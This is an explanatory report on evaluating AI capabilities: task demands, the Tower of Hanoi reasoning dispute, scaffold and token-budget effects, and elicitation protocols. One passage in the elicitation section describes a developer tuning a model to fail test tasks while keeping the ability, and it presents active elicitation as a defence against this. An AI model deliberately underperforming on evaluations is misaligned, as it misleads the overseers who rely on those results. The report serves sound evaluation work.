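The *Standards* are about people, and applying their terms to AI systems is an analogy. The closest published transfer is *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024), which borrows the idea of *task demands* from developmental psychology. The paper informally defines a task demand as a feature of a task that poses challenges unrelated to the capacity the task is meant to measure. For example, a young child may fail a test because she misunderstood the question or forgot part of it, even though she has the ability. Reducing a task demand is effectively an accommodation in the *Standards*' sense.

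The analogy is weakest when it comes to deciding who needs help. Examiners can compare blind students with sighted ones, and they know from long experience that sight and knowledge of history are separate. A language model has no obvious comparison group, and nobody knows in advance which skills are separate inside a network. An evaluator can instead compare tasks, giving the same model the aid on tasks that contain the suspected obstacle and on otherwise similar tasks that don't, then checking whether the aid helps much more when the obstacle is present.

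The law requires aids for people partly to ensure equal treatment, whereas the only reason to give a model an aid is to reach an accurate conclusion. A student who is given a reader for an exam usually doesn't have one afterwards, and Lovett warns that a score obtained with an aid may not predict performance without it. The opposite mistake is at least as likely with AI products, because a customer may never use the model without the tools the evaluator removed.

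### Obstacles for small models and large ones

Hu and Frank tested whether task demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. They measured four abilities in 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding test of each. In the more demanding grammar test, they showed the model two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and the same sentence ending in "chairs", and asked it to reply with the number of the more correct one. In the less demanding test, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability, without asking it a question.

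For analogies and trick arithmetic questions, Hu and Frank compared asking a model to produce the answer with checking whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than the others on a fixed list. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and predicting the last word of a passage, though only just for grammar (p = 0.046), and was not significant for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also followed one model through its training, and the less demanding test revealed the ability earlier in both domains they checked.

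This early result comes from models that had not been fine-tuned. Developers now train most models to follow instructions, so understanding the question should be a smaller obstacle. The ranking of the methods also isn't universal. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be hard to reject.

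Later work found that stronger models still face other obstacles. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how Mitchell's group tested OpenAI's o3, Claude and Gemini on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The models did badly when given the puzzles as images, but in some cases they stated the right rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged a detail such as the size of the grid.

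Supplying the grids as text, with a number for each colour, raises the models' scores. But it also gives them numbers that a person looking at colours does not have, and Gemini based one of its rules on numerical properties of the colour codes. When the models answered the text version correctly, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The change removed one obstacle but added a possible shortcut, which a higher score alone would not have revealed.

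### Two ways to misjudge a model

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, name two errors that come from judging models by human standards. One is *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that a model that fails a test always lacks the ability being tested. They compare it to concluding that a student cannot solve a problem because he failed to do it in his head, even though he solves it immediately with pen and paper. A test's demand excuses a failure only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability. Asking for an explicit verdict on two sentences meets both conditions if the ability being tested is sensitivity to grammar.

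*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the refusal to count a model's success because the model used a method that people do not. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way, but one that looks up memorised sums cannot, because it fails on new ones. This argument concerns the computation inside the model, so it gives no reason to credit the network with work that a calculator did.

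It is often hard to tell whether a demand is independent of the ability being tested. One dispute involved letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human performance on several analogy tasks. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People must also track positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

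If the claim is about seeing analogies, counting looks like an access skill. But an interpreter could help a model search for the rule as well as count. A numbered copy of the shuffled alphabet would remove the counting and leave the rest of the puzzle unchanged. If the models then did about as well as on the ordinary alphabet, the defence would be right, but if they still failed, Lewis and Mitchell would have the better case.

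### The Tower of Hanoi

A larger dispute began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To move the largest of N discs, the player must first move the other N − 1 out of the way, then move them all again afterwards. Each extra disc therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N discs take at least 2^N − 1 moves.

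The Apple researchers asked for the complete list of moves, took 25 samples per puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and beyond some size accuracy fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

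In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he credits mostly to Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test had partly measured how much space the model had for its answer. He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, and the table uses this figure. The last column shows how often a model would produce a flawless list if it had a 99% chance, an invented figure, of getting each move right, independently of the others.

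| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

With 13 discs the list does not fit into 64,000 tokens, so any model would score zero. That criticism was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the sizes above 12 from their revised version. But the limit cannot explain failures at eight discs, where the list takes up about 4% of those tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models stop long answers early even when they have room to continue, as some wrote that they were doing. This explanation doesn't fit the errors well, because stopping early leaves the list incomplete but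 doesn't put a wrong move in it. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen was also right about another puzzle in the same study, in which pairs of people cross a river by boat under a safety rule. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the researchers had counted the models' failures on those versions. They have since limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs, and they point out that the models mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

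#### What changes when the model may write a program

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy with fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. Shojaee and colleagues reject this kind of aid. They compare asking for it to a student complaining in a calculus exam that software could do the integral, when the teacher wants to know whether the student understands integration.

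Which side is right depends on the ability being tested. If the test is meant to measure whether a model can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake, letting it write a program is a modification, because the computer that runs the program carries out the steps. If the test is meant to measure whether the model knows a method that solves the puzzle for any number of discs, typing out 32,767 moves is an irrelevant obstacle and a program is a fair way to answer. Even then, a correct program would be weak evidence of understanding, because standard programs for this puzzle are probably in the training data. Success on a variant with an unfamiliar rule would be stronger evidence.

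When Shojaee and colleagues put a solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models failed at about the same point as they had without it. Finding a method was therefore probably not the main difficulty. The experiment supports a claim about long unaided execution much better than one about reasoning in general.

#### Replications and a million moves

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the output limit in another way, by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. They ran ten trials for each number of discs, and the model still failed at around eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They had trouble from four discs on and often moved discs back and forth endlessly. The model did much better on solvable river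 crossings, and reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

Asking for a few moves at a time shortens each answer, but it doesn't reduce the total number of moves, each of which is a chance to make a mistake. As the table shows, even a model that gets 99% of moves right would seem to collapse between five and ten discs. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In that study, models received an explicit method and had to list the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle with randomly relabelled discs. The decline in accuracy fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. However, one of the Apple results does not fit a constant error rate, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong within 50 moves with 12 discs but got past 100 with ten.

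If accumulated errors are the main obstacle, correcting each move should remove it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that does this. It makes a separate request for each move, discards answers that show signs of trouble, and collects votes until one move leads by a set margin. If votes are independent and right 99% of the time, and all wrong votes favour the same move, a margin of four votes lets a wrong move through about once in 96 million steps. The system solved a 20-disc puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. This shows what a model can do inside software that checks every step. If the claim is that the model can keep a long sequence correct without help, the voting is a modification, because it does the correcting.

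### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A more recent case concerns memory. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover by playing. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which favours no provider, and 99.9% on a Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. Such features handle a record that grows too long for the model to take in at once, for example by summarising or dropping older parts. Both scores appeared on the same day, so the 37-point difference comes from the harness, not from progress between versions.

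On one reading, the features are an accommodation. The ability being tested is working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, and nobody calls it an aid when human players use their own memory to do this. A harness that loses early discoveries would make the model relearn them. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark fits this reading.

The other reading is that deciding what to remember is part of learning a new game, so software that helps with the decision does some of the learning. The Next Web took roughly this view in the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, and for ranking models it clearly is. Comparing one developer's model on its own harness with another's on the standard one would mix differences between the models with differences between the harnesses.

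Whether the 99.9% shows what Astra can learn depends largely on who selects the information to keep. If the model writes its own summaries and the software only stores them, the score is good evidence that the model can learn the games. If fixed rules written by engineers pick out what matters, the score measures the system as a whole. The interaction test could help here, because features that only relieve a shortage of memory should raise scores on games with long records and do almost nothing on games short enough to fit in full.

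### Deciding about a particular aid

Testers should define the ability before choosing the aids, in enough detail that another person could identify the steps it involves. They should then check whether each aid performs any of those steps. An aid that does may still be worth allowing, but the test then measures a different ability, or measures the system instead of the model.

| Aid | An ability it leaves alone | An ability it partly replaces |
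|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Setting up a physics problem | Multiplying |
| Web search | Weighing evidence found in sources | Answering from memory |
| Extra time | Proving a theorem | Answering within a time limit |
| Memory file | Working out a game's rules | Keeping track of a long game unaided |
| Human hint | Solving the problem, if the hint only explains the answer format | Solving the problem, if the hint suggests a method |

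Even for a single ability, some of these aids change what the test measures in some cases but not in others. A web search may return background facts or a page with the solution, so the evaluator has to read the results. For a language model, extra time usually means permission to write more intermediate reasoning. That is an accommodation for most purposes, but not when the claim is about what the model can do without written reasoning.

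A memory file that stores the model's own notes leaves the reasoning to the model, but one that updates itself may do some of that reasoning. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) reports that a tool for tracking the remaining possibilities in a deduction game substantially improved long chains of deduction, though it did not remove unsupported inferences in every model. If such a tool also crosses out the possibilities that a new clue excludes, it does some of the deduction for the model.

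An evaluator should also check that the model used the aid. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) audited six models that could call image tools and found that models sometimes called a tool without using its output. A simple check is to replace the output with something irrelevant. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the output.

Hints from people need the most care, since people can give away an answer without realizing it. Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a horse in Germany who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been watching for small changes of expression and using them to decide when to stop tapping. The same control works for a model, so someone who has not seen the solution should write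 the hints.

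## How much do scaffolds, tools and computing budgets change the result?

GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 when only its scaffold was changed. Other scaffold changes have made almost no difference, and some have lowered the score. The systems discussed here are *agents*, which use tools to work through a task in many steps without a person directing each one.

### One agent at work

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an agent that Epoch AI built in 2026 to work on open problems in mathematics. The agent has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agent's parts are typical of current agents, and each makes up for something that a language model lacks. The run below is a simplified illustration.

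The scaffold first sends the model a prompt containing the conjecture, the rules and a list of tools. The model can only produce text, so it cannot run a program. To check some small cases, it writes a *tool call*, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies the input, in this case a few lines of Python. The scaffold recognises the call, runs the program in an isolated environment, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which writes the next step. The model can then use exact calculations where it would otherwise have to guess. Evaluators use the name ReAct for a scaffold with little more than this loop.

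The scaffold also cuts long outputs short and stops slow commands, because a program may print a million lines or never finish. METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, found that one ready-made agent performed very poorly until it had these two safeguards.

The model retains nothing between calls and works only from the text that the scaffold sends. The model can take in a limited amount of text at once, and a run of many hours can easily exceed that limit. Epoch's agent therefore has a memory outside that text and a to-do list. It can also delegate part of the problem to a *subagent*, a separate run of the model that works on its own text and returns its results, which keeps the details out of the main text.

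A language model cannot take back a token once it has written it, so it needs a way to recover from mistakes. When the proof checker Lean rejects a draft, the scaffold adds the error message to the text and the model tries again. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that on two benchmarks, agents almost never finished a run without a failed tool call. Agents that corrected an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, although some of that difference may be because errors are easier to fix on easier tasks.

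Finally, the model submits a proof, and the scaffold passes the file to a checker in a second isolated environment. The checker accepts the file only if it proves the original statement or its negation. Throughout the run, a tool reports how much money and time remain, since the model cannot reliably track them by itself. The run ends when the checker accepts a proof or when the agent has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

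### Gains measured in training compute

Ten extra points on a maths benchmark and ten on a programming benchmark may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, such as a tool, and would need training compute C′ to reach the same score without it. The *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the enhancement.

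One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks for maths and factual knowledge. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and Toolformer about 1.5 × 10²², so the gain was equivalent to a factor of more than 20 in training compute. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though one of its tools was a translator, so the gain there was a factor of about 1.

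Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed produced a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some produced gains above 20. Any extra training typically used less than 1% as much computing as the original training. The computing needed to run the enhanced models varied much more. One agent built on GPT-3.5 scored higher on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 did with a basic prompt. This was a gain of more than 10, but the agent used about 80 times as much computing per problem.

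These figures are out of date, since they cover models only up to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, mostly the ones that introduced each technique. Inventors tend to test a technique where they expect it to work, so the figures are probably too high for other tasks. For step-by-step reasoning, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they used results from more recent models. The unit also doesn't work for tasks that a bare model cannot do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, which are the tasks where a scaffold matters most.

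### What scaffolding added to GPT-4

In 2024 METR published an experiment that separated the effect of a developer's further training from the effect of scaffolding, using 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming problems, server repairs and research questions. METR first ran three versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold: the raw network before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, and the March and June 2023 releases. It then kept the June version and improved the scaffold.

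| Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's further training, basic scaffold | 5 ± 2% | 30 ± 6% |
| METR's scaffolding, June 2023 model | 30 ± 6% | 38 ± 6% |

METR's additions included tools for file editing, web browsing and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one. Together, these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two margins of error are independent, the gain is roughly 8 ± 8.5 points, so the data fit no gain about as well as a gain of 16. OpenAI's training added 26 points by METR's calculation, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the full agent.

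The first gain came from changing the model and the second from changing the configuration. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to raise an agent's abilities dramatically once its developer has trained the model competently for such work. The 26-point gain may be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw network. The 8-point gain may be an underestimate, because METR could not retrain GPT-4 freely and left several obvious techniques untried.

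However, the choice of scaffold could easily lower the score. METR also tested AutoGPT and a version of ReAct from the LangChain software library, both popular at the time. Both did noticeably worse than METR's own simple scaffold running the same model.

### Same model, different scaffold

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project led from Princeton, is the broadest comparison from 2025. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. Where they could compare scaffolds, one written for the benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. The benchmark-specific scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent must use a published paper's code to reproduce its results, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repair tasks.

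They also compared four models at lower and higher reasoning settings. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract says that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the count does not support this because it includes ties. For the Anthropic models, "high" meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about large budgets. In a newer comparison, on a coding leaderboard from Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra passed 62 of 196 checkpoints at the highest effort and 57 at medium, by one measure. The highest effort cost about three times as much, though the two runs also used different versions of the scaffold.

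The leaderboard's best-known example of a scaffold effect compares two agents that also used different models. On a web navigation benchmark, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and one using GPT-5 cost $171, with a difference in accuracy of only two points. The ninefold difference in cost therefore reflects a change of model as well as scaffold.

A better example came in December 2025, when the leaderboard's developers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had replaced their scaffold, CORE-Agent, with one built on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. They checked his results and gave these scores for four Claude models:

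| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The benchmark has 45 tasks, and *CORE-Bench Hard*, the results page, lists a single run for nearly every entry. The reversal for Opus 4.1 therefore amounts to four tasks and could be chance. The 16 extra tasks for Opus 4.5 are much harder to explain that way, and the better scaffold also cost about half as much to run. (Correcting grading errors later raised the 78% to 95%.)

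Two months later, METR got a very different result with the same model and the same commercial scaffold. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Code with METR's version of ReAct on Opus 4.5, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with Triframe on GPT-5. ReAct and Triframe are METR's general scaffolds. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals.

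Neither commercial scaffold was significantly better than the one it was compared with. METR recalculated the horizons many times on random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, practically a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Before accepting this result, METR read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds did unusually badly, and corrected the scores of right answers that its software had rejected over a stray space or line break.

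CORE-Bench's developers offer two hypotheses for their result. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. METR's tie fits the second hypothesis better, since tuning for Claude Code should have given Opus 4.5 an advantage there over plain ReAct as well. But the tasks differ, and METR's setup may have put the commercial scaffolds at a disadvantage because they were designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply.

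### Token budgets

A *token budget* limits how much text a model may read and write during a run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a fixed budget can cut off long tasks, which need more tokens, while still allowing a full attempt at short ones. One AISI test, a simulated multi-stage cyberattack, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

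The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that about 8% of the institute's cyber tasks took agents more than 10 million tokens to solve, and a few took 50 million. Success on two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million tokens to ten million.

AISI caps its published time horizons for cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the cap keeps results comparable between models, and without it success rates are so high that nobody could calculate a horizon. The cap is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it means the published figures understate what the newest systems can do. AISI reports that two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of its longest separate tasks even under the cap. Those tasks take a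 person up to 12 hours, so human working time is at best a rough guide to how many tokens an agent will need.

Evaluators can estimate the effect of a smaller budget without repeating the test. They run the agent once with a generous limit, note how many tokens it had used when it finished, and count the run as a failure at every budget below that number. METR used this method in 2024 and found that its GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens, one sixtieth of what AISI's long test required. In 2026 METR gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens. With Claude Code, performance was still rising near that limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

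Extra tokens seem to help an agent that was still making progress when it ran out, but not one that was stuck. Agents that know their budgets pace themselves, so a run with a generous limit may waste time that a tighter limit would have saved.

### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Epoch AI's results show how one model's success varied with its budget on unusually hard tasks. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. In Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each made one attempt at each of the 68 resulting conjectures, using the agent described above. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) settled none.

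An accounting error provides the clearest evidence of how the budget affects the result. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the run at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and the attempts that hit the $300 limit had really spent around $550. In that run the model also disproved a third conjecture, at a cost of $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the score. So with the same model and scaffold, the result was two of 68 at $300 and three at about $550. The comparison is imperfect because the budget tool showed about $140 remaining when the model had really spent $300, and the model might have worked differently with the correct figure.

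Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Across all attempts, Astra settled five of the 68 at least once. The table below shows the results of applying METR's method to the published costs.

| Problem number | Attempts | Solved within $100 | Within $200 | Within $300 | At any cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 126 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
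| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 548 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 571 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Within $300, Astra solved two problems every time and never solved the other three. More attempts with the same limit would probably have added little, since each solution to those three cost between $363 and $1,384. At $100 per problem, Astra's most likely score would have been zero, which is what the other four models scored at $300. Their zeros therefore don't show how far they were from a solution.

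Larger budgets also brought diminishing returns. The benchmark run solved two conjectures for roughly $20,000, or $10,000 each. All the attempts together solved five for over $220,000, or at least $44,000 each. Of the 63 conjectures left unsolved, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each, 172 in total. Because the extra attempts also varied the agent's setup, the added solutions cannot be attributed to the larger budget alone.

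Part of the money pays for translating an argument into Lean, which can be a huge job. The proof for an earlier Erdős problem, solved by an OpenAI model, took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines of Lean. A budget that covers finding an argument may not cover formalising it. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems elsewhere had brought the number of solved problems to 17, many through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs.

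### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

On software repair, the choice of scaffold seems to matter less with stronger models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares OpenCode, a full coding product, with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of Python. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode scored about 6 points higher with Qwen3-Max and 2.67 points higher with its stronger successor, Qwen3.7-Max. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores on the same benchmark from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the scores range only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

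Some narrowing of the gap between scaffolds is inevitable near the top of a scale, where there are fewer failures left to fix. The benefit of a better scaffold also shrank in relative terms. The best scaffold had about 30% fewer failures than the worst with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only about 16% fewer with the Opus models. However, the survey lists fewer scaffolds for the Opus models and treats two different models as one.

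Other results suggest the opposite. On CORE-Bench, the strongest of the four Claude models gained the most from a change of scaffold. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style workflows in several languages, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than a percentage point across scaffolds. On Snorkel AI's test of financial modelling in spreadsheets, GPT-6 Astra passed 16 of 101 tasks (15.8%) in Codex and eight (7.9%) in ChatGPT.

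Weak models may also be unable to use an elaborate scaffold. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviews each step before the agent takes it. Compared with a code-only scaffold, this review raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 4 points but lowered the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's by 12. The weak reviewer replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good. *Beyond the Model* also suggests a threshold, with complex scaffolds helping most in the middle of the capability range.

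These findings are compatible if scaffolds help in several ways. Some features prompt the model to do things that a better model does unprompted, such as planning or checking its work, so their value should fall as models improve. Others supply things that skill can't replace, such as a working Lean checker or a record of the last 15 hours. A third group matches the test's formats, such as the one for editing files, to those the model learned in training. A mismatch can occur with strong models as easily as with weak ones. Stronger models also attempt longer tasks, which put more strain on memory and budgets, so the need for scaffolding can fall on any fixed set of tasks but stay high on the tasks that evaluators care about.

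Developers may eventually train models to do more of what scaffolds now do for them. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) examines whether a model can learn to do this by itself. It considers the possibility that reproducing a scaffold's whole procedure takes a larger model, or more reasoning steps, than carrying out each separate call. If so, even a strong model could keep benefiting from a scaffold.

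### Separating the scaffold from the model

To separate the effects of the model and the configuration, an evaluator has to change one at a time. S(M₂, C) − S(M₁, C) is the effect of a new model in a fixed configuration, and S(M, C₂) − S(M, C₁) is the effect of a new configuration on a fixed model. The survey includes both kinds of comparison for software repair. In mini-SWE-agent, moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 raised the score by 24 points, from 52.8% to 76.8%, while the spread between scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 20 points. An analysis of a benchmark agent called ALE-Claw, summarised in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), also found a larger spread between models than between scaffolds. Another analysis found small changes in success but up to 40-fold differences in the tokens used per solved task, so the choice of scaffold may greatly affect cost even when it barely changes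 the score.

The effect of changing the model depends on the scaffold, and vice versa. In the CORE-Bench table, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 lowers the score by 9 points in CORE-Agent and raises it by 36 in Claude Code. An evaluator who had used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that the newer model was worse at reproducing research.

Averages can hide this dependence. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, with 156 cases for each combination. Averaged over the models, compliance ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across the scaffolds. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four when a reviewer checked its answers (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to find the rules through a search tool (82.1%). Another model's score hardly varied. The test for whether scaffold effects differ between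 models gave p = 0.07, so this evidence is only suggestive. Testing every model in every scaffold is the right way to answer the question, but it needs many more cases than comparing averages does.

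## How does an evaluator elicit a capability, step by step?

An evaluator can't test every configuration, so she has to search for a good one on a limited budget, without fooling herself about what she has found. METR published guidelines for this work in 2024. It wrote them with autonomous agents in mind but thinks the method should suit other abilities too. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) summarises a checklist that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote for its own researchers. The steps below draw on both and follow one invented case.

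### The ability and the adversary

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into web servers through known flaws. She first writes down what counts as success, such as reading a secret file on a practice server. She also writes down who she worries might misuse the model, such as a lone criminal who is a competent programmer with two weeks to spare and $2,000 for computing.

The evaluator can use this description to settle several later questions. The criminal can write prompts and download a public scaffold, so the evaluator should do both. He can reach the model only through its developer's website, so he cannot change its parameters, whereas a foreign agency that had stolen the parameters could. UK AISI points out that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, knowledge of the subject (which they need for writing prompts and judging answers) and computing power.

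METR aims to estimate what someone could get out of a model with a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. It also sees active elicitation as a defence against cheating. A developer might adjust a model so that it fails the test tasks but keeps most of the ability, and this is harder to do successfully when the evaluator is trying to raise the score.

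### Why some tasks must stay unseen

The evaluator has 200 practice servers and needs some for improving the configuration and others for measuring the result. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, published advice that builds on the UK protocol. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends three separate groups: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. She uses 4 servers for exploring, 146 for tuning (her *development set*) and 50 for the final score (her *held-out test set*). Servers with the same flaw should go into the same group, because otherwise a prompt that describes the flaw will score well on the test for the wrong reason.

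NAAIMES calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. A short calculation shows why. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 configurations and, to save money, runs each on only 50 development tasks. Suppose also that all 20 are equally good, with a true success rate of 50%. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7.1 points, and the best of 20 independent scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate:

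50 + 1.87 × 7.1 ≈ 63%

If she reports the winner's score, she will claim a 13-point gain that does not exist. On 50 fresh tasks, the same configuration will average 50%. The table gives the average best score for other searches in which every configuration has a true rate of 50%.

| Configurations tried | 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 54% |
| 20 | 63% | 57% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% |

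These figures assume that the scores are independent. If all the configurations tend to succeed on the same easy tasks and fail on the same hard ones, their scores move together and the winner's lead is smaller. Chance can also make the evaluator discard her best configuration, which a held-out set cannot prevent. If one of the 20 really succeeded 55% of the time, it would usually score below a weaker one that got lucky. Only more tasks or more runs per task make this less likely.

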